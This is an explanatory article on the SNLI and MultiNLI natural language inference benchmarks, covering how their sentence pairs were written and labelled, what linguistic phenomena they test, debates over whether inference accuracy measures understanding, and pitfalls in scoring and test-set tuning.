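# SNLI and MultiNLI: natural language inference benchmarks as a measure of sentence understanding in neural models

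## The inference task and the argument for using it as a test

In natural language inference, a person or program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, conflicts with it, or does neither. Older work calls this task recognizing textual entailment. Two large collections of English sentence pairs have served as its standard tests: the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), released in 2015 with about 570,000 pairs, and the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MultiNLI), released in 2017 with about 433,000. Both were designed to measure sentence understanding in neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting many numerical weights to make their answers more accurate.

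In 2015 Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, introduced SNLI with pairs like these:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A soccer game with multiple males playing. | Some men are playing a sport. | entailment |
| A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country. | The man is sleeping | contradiction |
| An older and younger man smiling. | Two men are smiling and laughing at the cats playing on the floor. | neutral |

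Entailment means that the hypothesis is true given the premise, contradiction means that it is false, and neutral means that it may be either. Five crowd workers labelled each of these pairs, and the label that at least three chose became the gold label, which a model has to match. All five agreed about the soccer game and the sleeping man, but one labelled the pair about the cats as entailment.

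### How strict the labels are

A common definition in formal semantics is stricter: one text entails another if the second is true in every possible circumstance in which the first is true. The soccer pair fails that test because the males might be boys, but all five annotators, judging as ordinary readers do, still labeled it as entailment.

That looser standard goes back to the Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenges, a series of competitions that a European research network called PASCAL began in 2005. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) defines a text T as entailing a hypothesis H when, typically, a human reading T "would infer that H is most likely true". One of its examples pairs a news item about an airport shootout that killed a Mexican cardinal in May 1993 with the hypothesis that the cardinal died in 1993. In theory he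 could have been badly wounded and lived into 1994, but the annotators marked the pair true because the guidelines told them to accept very probable inferences. They could also use common background knowledge, such as that a company has a chief executive who is an employee and a person, but not specialised facts, such as the price Yahoo paid for Overture. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* still used this definition in 2011.

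The definition depends on what readers conclude and ignores whether the text justifies it, so a mistake that most readers make would count as an entailment. The linguists Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch made a related complaint in *Local Textual Inference* (2005). They sorted the inferences that people draw from a text into entailments proper, things that a wording takes for granted or conventionally implies, unstated things that a listener takes the speaker to mean, and a vaguer class that rests on general knowledge of the world. They argued that some of the PASCAL examples belong in none of these classes.

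Whether two sentences contradict each other depends on whether they describe the same event. "The man is sleeping" conflicts with the premise about the uniform only if both sentences concern the same man at the same moment. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, a sentence about a boat sinking in the Pacific contradicts one about a boat sinking in the Atlantic if there was one sinking, but the pair is neutral if there may have been two. Neither assumption works for every pair. If annotators never assume a shared event, only sweeping universal claims can contradict each other. If they always assume one, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the US Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about having a sandwich for lunch. Bowman and colleagues eased the problem, but did not fully remove it, by tying both sentences of a pair to a single photographed scene.

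### Predecessors, and why they were too small

Experts built the earlier test collections, which held hundreds of examples. FraCaS, a set of 346 inference problems from 1996, covered quantifiers, negation, comparatives, verbs of belief and other topics in semantics, but the project never ran an evaluation with it, according to a survey of language benchmarks (AL Jallad, Ghneim and Rebdawi, 2025). For the first RTE challenge, annotators picked or wrote pairs, mostly from news text, to fit seven applications such as question answering and machine translation. Two judges agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs. The organisers discarded the rest, then removed another 13% of the original pairs as possibly controversial, which left 567 pairs for development and 800 for testing.

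Researchers use three separate sets of data. They train a model on the training data, then compare versions and tune settings on the development data. They hold back the test data until the end, to score the finished model on new pairs. The usual score is accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model's label matches the gold label. A baseline is a deliberately simple method whose score other methods should exceed. The first RTE challenge had only two answers, true and false, in equal numbers, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%. Across the first five challenges, median accuracy was between 56% and 62%.

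In *SemEval-2014 Task 1*, Marelli, Bentivogli and colleagues (2014) wanted to test whether a system could combine word meanings into sentence meanings, without the proper names and encyclopaedic facts that fill RTE pairs. Their collection, SICK (Sentences Involving Compositional Knowledge), has about 10,000 pairs, which they made by simplifying captions of photographs and videos and rewriting them in predictable ways. For example, they rewrote "A sea turtle is hunting for fish" as a near-paraphrase with "food" in place of "fish", a negated version, and a version in which the fish hunts the turtle. A baseline that always answers "neutral" gets 56.7% on SICK, and the best system in the 2014 competition got 84.6%. However, the rewriting left clues to the labels, and one team found that checking for negative words was enough to identify 86.4% of the contradictions.

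SICK's training half holds 4,934 pairs by its makers' count (Bowman and colleagues put it at 4,500). That is small for a neural network, which has enough weights to memorise a few thousand examples without finding any rule that carries over to new ones. Bowman and colleagues trained an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word while carrying a memory forward, on SICK alone. It labelled every training pair correctly but only 71.3% of the test pairs. When they trained the same kind of network on SNLI first and then on SICK, test accuracy rose to 80.8%, at that time the best result for a neural network without hand-built additions. The third RTE challenge supplied only 800 training examples, and even training on SNLI first did not produce a competitive score. Before SNLI, a poor result from a neural network on these tests could mean that the network was bad at representing meaning or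 only that it had seen too little data, and researchers could not tell which.

### The argument, premise by premise

The reasoning that leads from skill at the task to understanding of sentences has four steps, and different authors supplied them:

1. Anyone who understands two sentences can tell whether one follows from the other or conflicts with it.
2. The task demands little else that is hard for a machine.
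3. The test pairs call on most of what understanding a sentence involves.
4. A model that does not understand sentences will get pairs wrong.

If all four hold, accuracy on the pairs is a measure of understanding.

Condoravdi, Crouch and colleagues gave the plainest defence of the link between understanding and inference in *Entailment, Intensionality and Text Understanding* (2003). They argued that anyone who understands the sentences "No civilians were killed in the Najaf suicide bombing" and "Two civilians died in the Najaf suicide bombing" can see that they conflict. They called recognising such contradictions a minimal, necessary criterion for understanding, but not a sufficient one. Bowman and colleagues went further, claiming that nearly all questions about meaningfulness in language reduce to entailment and contradiction in context.

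Condoravdi and colleagues qualify even the modest version. A reader who does not know that belladonna is deadly nightshade will miss that an instruction to uproot one is an instruction to uproot the other. This reader lacks knowledge of botany but may have perfect English. Any test that allows inferences that depend on background knowledge will therefore fail some readers who understand the sentences well enough.

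The strongest argument for the task is that it demands little besides understanding. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) introduced MultiNLI in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*. They point out that translation and dialogue systems need other difficult abilities as well as understanding, such as composing structured output or retrieving things from memory, so their failures are hard to trace. In the inference task, a model reads two sentences and picks one of three labels. Condoravdi and colleagues had made a similar point about dialogue systems, where a good model of a narrow task, such as booking a flight, can make up for bad language processing.

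How much of sentence understanding the task tests depends on the sentence pairs. Williams and colleagues list what a model must handle in principle: entailments between words, quantifiers, pronouns and other references, tense, belief, modality (what may, must or should be so), and ambiguity. They acknowledge that SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, hardly tests several of these. Modal verbs occur in fewer than 1% of SNLI's development pairs, against 28% of MultiNLI's, and verbs of belief in fewer than 1% against 19%. A model could therefore score close to the best results on SNLI without understanding "should" or "believe".

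That leaves the claim that a model without understanding will get pairs wrong. Williams and colleagues made it explicit in a 2017 draft of their paper. Any model with good sentence understanding, they wrote, can be made to succeed at the task, and any model without it will fail on at least some typical examples. The phrase "can be made to" is a sensible hedge, since even a perfect reader has to learn the labelling conventions, such as when to assume that two boats are one boat. The second half of the claim is weaker than it looks. Failing on some typical examples is compatible with getting all the others right. Suppose that surface cues settle nine pairs in ten, and that a model exploits them perfectly and guesses among the three labels on the rest. Luck will give it a third of the remaining tenth, so its accuracy will be

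0.9 + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 0.93,

or 93%, with no understanding at all.

The draft's claim implies that a model that fails on no typical example must understand. We can't apply this in practice, because even a model that understands won't score perfectly. Individual annotators match the gold label on SNLI only 89% of the time. Average accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish the errors of a model that understands from those of a model that has learned the cues.

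Condoravdi and colleagues had recognized this danger in general terms. They observed that curing measles clears up the spots, but that clear skin is a poor test of a cure if bleach or make-up can produce it too. They replied by appealing to the intuition that drawing inferences is part of understanding, whereas spots are only a symptom of measles. That intuition may be right, but it concerns the ability to draw inferences, and a benchmark only records labels on a fixed list of pairs. A model may get those labels right without drawing inferences, as the check for negative words did on SICK. Later experiments that hid the premise from the model revealed comparable patterns in SNLI and MultiNLI.

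The final version of the MultiNLI paper omits the sentence about failure. Williams and colleagues instead argue that the only difficult machine learning problem a model must solve to succeed is extracting an effective and thorough representation of what the sentences mean. This argument is easier to defend, and it makes low scores informative, because a model that does badly despite enough training data can't be excused by the difficulty of writing fluent output or searching a memory. But high scores are evidence of understanding only if one also assumes that a model can't succeed without such a representation, which is what the omitted sentence claimed.

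*The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (Nangia, Williams and colleagues, 2017) describes a competition on MultiNLI that admitted only sentence encoders, models that turn each sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers without seeing the other sentence. The organisers barred cross-sentence attention, which lets a model compare the words of the premise and hypothesis directly. They explained that models with such attention do well, but that much of the variation among them lies in how they line up related sentences and much less in how they represent meaning. Accuracy could therefore rise without any improvement in how a model represents meaning. AL Jallad and colleagues, who still recommend the task in 2025 as a way to evaluate language understanding, warn that designers can learn little about a model's strengths and weaknesses from a high score alone.

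### Sentences without a world

Another objection is that the task only tests how sentences relate to each other, while speakers also relate sentences to things. This would hold even if every model got its score without shortcuts. Condoravdi and colleagues distinguish knowing what the world would have to be like if a text were true from knowing where texts agree or disagree. Tests of entailment and contradiction directly measure only the second ability. Nangia and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that entailment does not require a system to ground its representations in anything outside them, "for better or worse". SNLI's premises describe real photographs, but Bowman and colleagues deliberately withheld the photographs from the workers so that each label would depend only on the text.

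Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, gave the best-known version of the worry about grounding. They define meaning as a relation M, a set of pairs (e, i) that match expressions with the communicative intents speakers use them to evoke. To understand an expression e is to recover its intent i, and intents concern something outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by underwater cable, and an intelligent octopus taps the line. The octopus knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict the replies. It then cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It handles small talk well, but when the remaining islander describes a coconut catapult, and later asks for help against a bear, the octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to.

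Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment is about what models can learn from predicting text alone. The worry for natural language inference is that the octopus might pass the test. After enough listening, it could presumably label a soccer game as a sport and a sleeping man as not inspecting uniforms, but it could not point to a ball. Bender and Koller also criticize SNLI's origins, saying that nobody really wanted to ask these questions about a text and that crowd work is a somewhat unnatural setting for communication.

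One reply comes from logic. In the standard systems, a conclusion can be proved from its premises exactly when it is true in every model in which the premises are true. Condoravdi and colleagues infer that the skills of relating texts to texts and relating texts to the world are connected, and that success in one can help with the other. The connection is real, but these models are abstract structures that interpret the vocabulary, so it does not extend to actual things. A reader who has "left" and "right" the wrong way round, but is otherwise consistent, will correctly infer from "the cup is left of the plate" that the plate is right of the cup. This reader will do as well as anyone on thousands of such pairs, but will pick the wrong cup when asked for the one on the left.

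Another reply, which Bender and Koller state themselves, is that a model trained on SNLI gets more than raw text, because a person has labeled each pair by whether one sentence entails or contradicts the other. They accept that a sufficiently sophisticated network might learn some aspects of meaning from data that specify relations between texts. They say it depends on one's perspective whether a model that reliably finds such relations has understood the sentences.

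The simplest reply is to claim less for the test. Condoravdi and colleagues proposed detecting entailment and contradiction as one metric in a collection, each for a different facet of understanding. On those terms, the lack of grounding is a limit on what the test covers rather than a defect in it. People who want the score to stand for understanding as a whole face a harder choice, which Bender and Koller discuss in the case of translation. Some programs learn to translate from separate bodies of text in two languages, with nothing connecting either language to the world. If these programs ever matched those that learn from human translations, Bender and Koller would conclude that accurate translation does not require understanding. They could say the same of natural language inference if a model without grounding labelled the pairs as well as people do, but someone who thinks understanding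 consists mostly of inference would count that result as success.

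## How the two data sets were collected and labelled

For both SNLI and MultiNLI, researchers took the premises from existing text and paid crowd workers to write the hypotheses. Each worker read a premise and wrote three sentences, one for each label. Other workers then relabelled some of the pairs as a check. Because every premise yields one pair per label, the three labels occur in nearly equal numbers, and a model that always gives the same answer does little better than chance. Each label also depends on how workers interpreted their instructions, so the exact wording of the instructions matters.

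### SNLI: captions without their photos

SNLI's premises come from Flickr30k, which has about 160,000 captions for about 30,000 photographs. Crowd workers wrote these captions for an earlier project, and Bowman and colleagues thought they suited the task better than the photographers' own captions. A photographer might write "Our trip to the Olympic Peninsula", while a stranger looking at the same photo tends to describe what is in it. About 4,000 training pairs from a pilot study use captions from another collection, VisualGenome.

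Bowman and colleagues posted the writing task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Workers saw the caption but not the photo. The instructions told them to use only the caption and what they knew about the world, and gave examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field":

| The worker writes a caption that | Example | Label |
|---|---|---|
| is definitely true of the photo | There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
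| might be true of the photo | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
| is definitely false of the photo | The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

Workers therefore had to imagine the photo. The original caption neither mentions a stick nor rules one out, so the sentence about the puppies may or may not fit. Assuming "the pets" are the two dogs, the sentence about the couch can't fit, because the dogs can't be running and sitting at once.

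The form also had a field for reporting problems and a link to a page of frequently asked questions. That page told workers not to reuse one sentence for many captions, and gave advice on length and complexity without setting a minimum. In their slides on the project, *A large annotated corpus of entailments and contradictions*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues report revising the page about ten times to discourage overly regular writing. They also threw out about 100 pairs that workers had flagged as faulty, some because the source caption was useless ("The image didn't load"), and caught about 20 cases of fraud.

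About 2,500 workers contributed. Their hypotheses average 8.3 tokens (words and punctuation marks), against 14.1 for the premises. Workers were free to choose what their sentences described. For a premise about a man singing or speaking into a microphone while he plays the piano, one worker wrote a contradiction in which he performs surgery on a giraffe while singing. This freedom gave SNLI more varied sentences than SICK's rewriting rules had produced, but it also let workers fall into habits that give away the label, as later experiments that hid the premise showed.

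### How a shared photo settles the boat problem

"A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if they describe the same sinking. Bowman and colleagues needed one rule for all pairs, but always assuming a shared event gives some unreasonable labels, and so does never assuming one. The same problem arises with people and places. "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if "the city" refers to New York.

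Captions make it natural to assume that both sentences describe the same event. The worker asks whether two captions could belong to the same photo, rather than whether two statements are about the same event. A photo of a boat sinking in the Pacific is not a photo of a boat sinking in the Atlantic, so the pair is a contradiction. Another example in the slides pairs Ruth Bader Ginsburg's appointment to the Supreme Court with someone's lunch. As statements, the two are unrelated. As captions ("Ruth Bader Ginsburg being appointed to the US Supreme Court" and "A man eating a sandwich for lunch"), they plainly belong to different photos, so a worker can comfortably call them a contradiction. Bowman (2016), in *The Stanford NLI Corpus Revisited*, credits the captions with providing a consistent definition of contradiction and reliable judgments from people with no training, which made a corpus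 of this size possible.

Even when both sentences describe the same photo, workers had to assume that a caption mentions whatever is prominent in the scene. Without that assumption, a photo of a judicial appointment could also show a man eating a sandwich at the back of the room. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, a worker who reads that a dog is lying in the grass can safely assume that it is the most prominent thing in the photo, and very likely the only dog. Some labels depend heavily on such assumptions. All five annotators judged that "A black race car starts up in front of a crowd of people" contradicts "A man is driving down a lonely road". Chen, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference*, point out that this holds only if the car and the man are on the same road at the same time. Otherwise the label would probably be neutral.

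One can test the assumption with a task called visual entailment, in which a photo replaces its caption as the premise while the hypothesis and the label stay the same. A hand check reported in *e-SNLI-VE* (2020) found that 30.6% of 150 neutral labels were wrong once the annotator could see the photo, and a larger check in *e-ViL* (2021) found 38.6%. Such errors are expected, since a photo shows details that its caption leaves out, such as whether there is a stick. The contradictions are a better test, because some of those details could have made a "definitely false" sentence true. Their reported error rate is under 1%, so workers who had never seen the photos were nearly always right that these sentences were false. According to *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), no earlier data set had the same people label a pair with both the caption and the photo, so some of the errors among neutral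 labels may be ordinary disagreement between annotators.

### What the instructions mean in logic

The words "definitely" and "might" in the instructions suggest a particular logical reading of the labels, which *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) tries to identify. Neutral pairs would be impossible if entailment meant "if *a* then *b*" and contradiction meant "if *a* then not *b*", where *a* is the premise, *b* is the hypothesis and "if" has its meaning in elementary logic. A conditional in that logic is true whenever its first part is false, so both conditionals are true when *a* is false. When *a* is true, one of them must be true, since *b* is either true or false.

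"Definitely true" is better understood as a claim about every situation that the premise could describe. With □ for "in every possible situation" and ◇ for "in at least one possible situation", the labels become:

- entailment: □(*a* → *b*)
- contradiction: □(*a* → ¬*b*)
- neutral: ◇(*a* ∧ *b*) and ◇(*a* ∧ ¬*b*)

So the dogs' caption entails "There are animals outdoors" because no possible photo fits the first but not the second. Under this definition, though, an impossible premise both entails and contradicts everything. Blanck and colleagues therefore require the premise to be possible (◇*a*) for both entailment and contradiction, and count any pair with an impossible premise as neutral, so that exactly one label applies to every pair. Impossible premises are rare in SNLI, because an accurate caption of a real photo describes something that happened.

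Without the added condition, *a* contradicts *b* exactly when *b* contradicts *a*, but with it the reverse can fail, because a sentence that a worker wrote to be false might be impossible in itself. Blanck and colleagues tested which definition of contradiction a model learns. They took RoBERTa, a neural network already trained on large amounts of general text, and trained it further on SNLI, with 75,000 of the pairs replaced by machine-written ones. Then they reversed 3,023 contradictions that the model had labelled correctly. It labelled 79.5% of the reversed pairs as contradictions, 20.1% as neutral and 0.4% as entailments.

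They read this as mild support for the version with the added condition, which says only that a reversed contradiction is not an entailment. The evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because ruling out one label of three is easier than naming the right one. Also, when they examined 50 of the reversed pairs that had turned neutral, 25 had "the man" in the first sentence and "a man" in the second, which in English suggests two different men, so the reversal had changed the meaning as well as the order.

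### Checking SNLI's labels

Bowman and colleagues had four other workers relabel each of about 57,000 pairs, a tenth of the total, which gave each pair five labels including the writer's own. The workers saw pairs in batches of five and chose one label for each. The instructions defined "definitely correct" to mean that any photo that fits the first caption must also fit the second, which is close to the formula for entailment. Some workers in an early batch were guessing at random, so Bowman and colleagues deleted their work and restricted the job to about 30 people they trusted. If those 30 did nearly all of the relabelling, each made more than 7,000 judgments on average.

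The gold label is the majority choice among these five votes. For example, one writer intended "Two woman are holding packages" (the typo is in the data) to follow from "Two women are embracing while holding to go packages". Three of the four checkers agreed and one chose neutral, so the gold label is entailment. In about 2% of pairs, the votes split two, two and one, so there was no majority. These pairs stay in the published files with a dash in place of the label, and researchers leave them out when they train or score models.

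SNLI's 570,152 pairs are split into 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing. No caption is used as a premise in more than one of these sets. Workers checked every development and test pair, but only about 37,000 of the training pairs. The other 513,000 or so have only the writer's label. The majority label differed from the writer's in 6.8% of the checked pairs. If the unchecked pairs are similar, a majority vote would change about 35,000 training labels.

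### MultiNLI: ten kinds of text

For MultiNLI, Williams and colleagues kept SNLI's procedure but replaced the image captions it used as premises. They wanted premises that covered roughly the full range of American English, so they took nine of the ten genres from the Open American National Corpus, a free collection of writing and transcribed speech, and compiled the tenth, fiction, from freely available stories.

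| Genre | Source | Training pairs | Mean premise length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Stories written between 1912 and 2010 | 77,348 | 14.4 |
| Government | Reports, speeches, letters and press releases from public websites | 77,350 | 24.4 |
| Slate | Articles from the magazine *Slate*, 1996–2000 | 77,306 | 21.4 |
| Telephone | Transcribed phone conversations, 1990–91 | 83,348 | 25.9 |
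| Travel | Berlitz travel guides | 77,350 | 24.9 |
| 9/11 | The 2004 report of the US commission on the September 11 attacks | 0 | 20.6 |
| Face-to-face | Transcribed conversations from Charlotte, North Carolina | 0 | 18.1 |
| Letters | Fundraising letters for charities | 0 | 20.0 |
| OUP | Oxford University Press books on textiles and child development | 0 | 25.7 |
| Verbatim | Short articles on language for general readers, 1990–96 | 0 | 28.3 |

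The first five genres supply all 392,702 training pairs. Every genre supplies 2,000 development pairs and 2,000 test pairs, for a total of 20,000 each. Half of the test pairs, the matched set, come from the training genres. The rest, the mismatched set, come from the other five genres, so researchers can check whether a model trained on phone calls and travel guides can also label fundraising letters. As in SNLI, no premise appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets.

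The claim that MultiNLI covers American English needs some qualification. The fiction includes work by Agatha Christie, who was English, and almost all the other text dates from 1990 to the early 2000s. Williams and colleagues also avoided genres too hard for untrained annotators. They left SNLI out of the release, but suggest that researchers can add it as an unusually large captions genre.

MultiNLI had no photos for its instructions to refer to, so the version for written non-fiction told workers that the line they were about to read would describe "a situation or event". They then wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about it, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Williams and colleagues wrote five versions of the instructions, each with its own examples and its own page of questions and answers. Slate, OUP, Government, Verbatim and Travel shared one,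 and the two spoken genres shared another. Fiction and Letters had one each, and so did the 9/11 report because of its emotional content. The paper describes an entailment as a sentence that is "necessarily true or appropriate whenever the premise is true". "Appropriate" is presumably there to cover lines that aren't statements, such as questions. These are still a problem, because according to *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), it makes no theoretical sense to ask whether a hypothesis in the form of a question is true.

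Williams and colleagues hired 387 workers through Hybrid, another crowd work platform. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, found that the most productive writer produced 9.6% of the examples and the top five about 22%. If writers have recognisable habits, a model could learn the habits of the people who also wrote the test pairs. Geva and colleagues found that telling a model who had written each pair had a small effect, raising its accuracy from 82.9% to 84.5%. When they tested models on writers whose pairs they had kept out of the training data, accuracy rose for some writers and fell for others. Adding some of a writer's pairs to the training data made little difference. They concluded that MultiNLI's writers differ mainly in how hard their examples are. The effects were much larger in two question-answering data sets in which fewer writers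 had produced most of the examples.

The check followed SNLI's, again with four more labels for each pair. Williams and colleagues also labelled 1% of the pairs themselves and paid workers a $1 bonus for each match. They checked only the development and test pairs, so every training label in MultiNLI is the writer's own. The results are close to SNLI's:

| Share of checked pairs | SNLI | MultiNLI |
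|---|---|---|
| Gold label matches the writer's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Gold label differs from the writer's label | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| No label has three votes | 2.0% | 1.8% |

In 2020, Bowman, who had helped create MultiNLI, and Palomaki and colleagues compared its collection procedure with four alternatives in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*. They acknowledge that no experimental research had gone into the procedure's design. They had 19 professional annotators write 8,500 training examples with each of the five methods. One alternative used a whole paragraph as the premise, and two gave the writer text to edit. The fourth asked for sentences that were true, or false, of the premise but not of a second, similar text. All four alternatives weakened the link between particular words and labels, but none made the data more useful for training models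 that would go on to other language tasks, where the original method reliably did best. The experiment didn't settle whether another procedure would give a better test, because they built no test sets.

### The boat again, without a photo

Williams and colleagues expected MultiNLI's annotators to disagree, as earlier annotators had, about whether two sentences describe the same event. They doubted that anyone could write rules about this that untrained workers would follow, and they had no reason to think that a method built around photos would suit government documents. To their surprise, a round of trial and error with the instructions brought agreement up to SNLI's level. They took this to mean that their annotators had settled on a single definition of the task.

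But workers may agree on a label even when the two sentences aren't clearly about the same thing, since they may all make the same assumption. Chen and colleagues examined 500 pairs from each data set and judged the reference ambiguous in about 47% of the SNLI pairs and 46% of the MultiNLI pairs. Those figures probably overstate the problem, because the pairs come from ChaosNLI, a collection that concentrates on cases where the original annotators were divided. Even when everyone assumes that both sentences describe the same event, it may be unclear which event is meant. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement* describes a premise about magnet schools undoing desegregation in Charlotte, with a hypothesis that says the same thing but uses the word "thanks". The hypothesis follows from the premise if the premise is about what happened, but contradicts it if the premise is about how regrettable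 that was.

The convention also causes problems when people use the data to build working systems. In fact-checking, a program often has to compare a claim with a sentence about something else, and the right answer is neutral. Chen and colleagues collected 1,143 comparisons between claims and Wikipedia sentences, and judged 905 of them neutral. They then took T5, another network already trained on general text, and trained it further on one data set at a time. After SNLI it recognised only 22% of the neutral pairs, and after MultiNLI 42%. It had learned to treat any two sentences as descriptions of the same scene. The test is deliberately hard, since Chen and colleagues picked only pairs that another inference model had labelled as entailment or contradiction. They also found some evidence about the cause when they trained a model on five inference data sets together. They repeated the training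 without the entailments and contradictions whose two sentences had few words in common, and with fewer neutral pairs to match. The share of neutral pairs that the model recognised rose from 54% to 69%.

### What language the two sets contain

Captions solved the boat problem at the price of leaving out much of English. Williams and colleagues measured the difference on the development sets, using an automatic parser for some categories and lists of words for others:

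| Pairs that contain | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 34% | 68% |
| Quantifiers (many, all, some) | 33% | 63% |
| Time words (then, today, names of months) | 19% | 36% |
| Negation | 5% | 31% |
| The word "if" | 4% | 15% |
| Comparatives and superlatives | 3% | 17% |
| Modal verbs (should, can) | under 1% | 28% |
| Verbs of belief (know, think) | under 1% | 19% |
| Discourse markers (however, despite) | under 1% | 14% |

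MultiNLI's premises are also longer than SNLI's (22.3 tokens on average versus 14.1), and more of them are complete sentences (91% versus 74%). Workers seldom wrote a hypothesis just by deleting words from the premise. Such hypotheses make up 2.5% of SNLI and 0.9% of MultiNLI.

SNLI therefore cannot test whether a model understands modal verbs, verbs of belief or words like "however". It is also a weak test of tense and the order of events, because a photo shows a single moment. It mainly tests everyday knowledge about visible scenes. Bowman checked 100 test pairs by hand and found that 47 needed such knowledge, for instance that someone making a snow angel is playing in snow, and 28 involved a relation between two words, such as "duck" and "bird". These figures are rough because the sample was small.

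The percentages for MultiNLI count pairs in which a word appears, whether or not the label depends on it. In SNLI, a third of the pairs contain a pronoun, but in only three of Bowman's 100 did a pronoun in the hypothesis refer back to something in the premise. In a telephone pair on Williams, Nangia and Bowman's project page, *The Multi-Genre NLI Corpus*, the speaker says that if everybody is on vacation in August, "we can dress a little more casual". The hypothesis is that the company allows no vacations in August. The premise contains both "if" and "can", but a model could label the pair correctly without understanding either word, using only the conflict between the two sentences about vacations in August.

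## How a score is computed and when a difference is real

A model's score on SNLI or MultiNLI is its accuracy, the share of pairs for which it predicts the gold label. All errors count equally, so labeling an entailment as neutral lowers the score as much as labeling it a contradiction. A prompted language model may answer in free text, so researchers need a rule for turning its answer into one of the three labels.

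SNLI scores leave out the 176 of its 10,000 test pairs that have no gold label. Hugging Face, a company that hosts data sets and models, labels these pairs −1 in its copy of SNLI and warns users to filter them out. A researcher who forgot to do so would count all 176 as errors, lowering a score of 90.0% to 88.4%.

The natural baseline is the score of a program that always gives the most common label. In SNLI's test set, that label is entailment, which applies to 3,368 of the 9,824 pairs. Williams and colleagues list the baselines for MultiNLI's two test sets on their project page.

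| Set | Pairs with a gold label | Labels | Score for always guessing the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI test | 9,824 | public | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI matched test | 9,796 | hidden | 36.5% |
| MultiNLI mismatched test | 9,847 | hidden | 35.6% |
| MultiNLI matched development | 9,815 | public | 35.4% |
| MultiNLI mismatched development | 9,832 | public | 35.2% |

Accuracy does not show which labels a model gets wrong. Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, tested several systems that translate both sentences into logical formulas and check whether the formulas conflict. Two had almost the same accuracy on SNLI, 51.1% and 51.9%, but one recognised 95% of the contradictions and 9% of the neutral pairs, while the other recognised 16% and 64%.

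### Who holds the answers

Anyone can download SNLI's test labels, so a researcher can try fifty versions of a model on the test pairs and publish the best score. The Stanford NLP Group's web page for the project, *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, lists nearly 70 published test scores, which the group collected informally from papers.

Williams and colleagues did not release MultiNLI's test labels. To get a score, a researcher runs a model on the unlabelled test pairs and uploads its answers to a website that holds the labels and returns the accuracy. The first such site was Kaggle, which hosts machine learning competitions. In the 2017 competition that Nangia and colleagues organised there, each team could submit answers twice a day for two weeks, while the public leaderboard showed accuracy on a random quarter of the test pairs. The organisers computed the final results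 from the other three quarters, so a team gained little by tuning its model to the leaderboard.

After the competition, the organisers opened Kaggle pages that score all the test pairs and have no deadline. GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks with one shared leaderboard, also provides test scores. Many researchers instead report accuracy on the development pairs, whose labels are public. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) did so for this reason in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. Unlike some researchers, they kept the development pairs out of training and tuning, so these pairs worked as a test set.

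### Choosing a model on the pairs that score it

Researchers tune a model's settings, called hyperparameters (one is how far each training step moves the weights), and keep the version with the highest development accuracy. Accuracy depends partly on skill and partly on luck with the particular development pairs, so the highest score tends to reflect good luck as well as skill. If the published score comes from the same pairs, it is too high. According to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), RoBERTa's developers selected their model and reported its score on the same development data.

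Fregonara and colleagues measured how much choosing a model on the test data raises its score on three smaller GLUE tasks, including one built from the RTE challenges. They trained eight kinds of pretrained network with 30 random settings each, and repeated the procedure 30 times with fresh splits of the data. They then compared the test accuracy of the version that did best on the test data with that of the version that did best on separate development data. Choosing on the test data raised accuracy by 1.3 to 2.8 points on the RTE task and by 0.2 to 0.9 points on a task about whether sentences are grammatical. For most networks, the gain was smaller than the ordinary variation between repetitions.

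The order of the models barely changed when they all had the same advantage. It stayed the same on RTE, and two adjacent models swapped places on each of the other two language tasks. But when Fregonara and colleagues gave the advantage to only one network at a time, that network moved up the ranking in 14 of the 24 combinations of network and language task. So a table can put the wrong model ahead if it mixes development scores from models selected on those same pairs with scores from models selected on other data.

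Fregonara and colleagues did not test MultiNLI. Scores there are probably inflated less than on the RTE task, because luck matters less on a set of nearly 10,000 pairs. RTE has only 2,767 labelled pairs to divide among training, development and testing. An experiment by McCoy and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of the inflation on MultiNLI. They trained BERT, a network pretrained on large amounts of general text, on MultiNLI 100 times with the same settings. Accuracy on the matched development pairs ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. Reporting only the best run would have added about 0.6 points to a score in the middle of that range.

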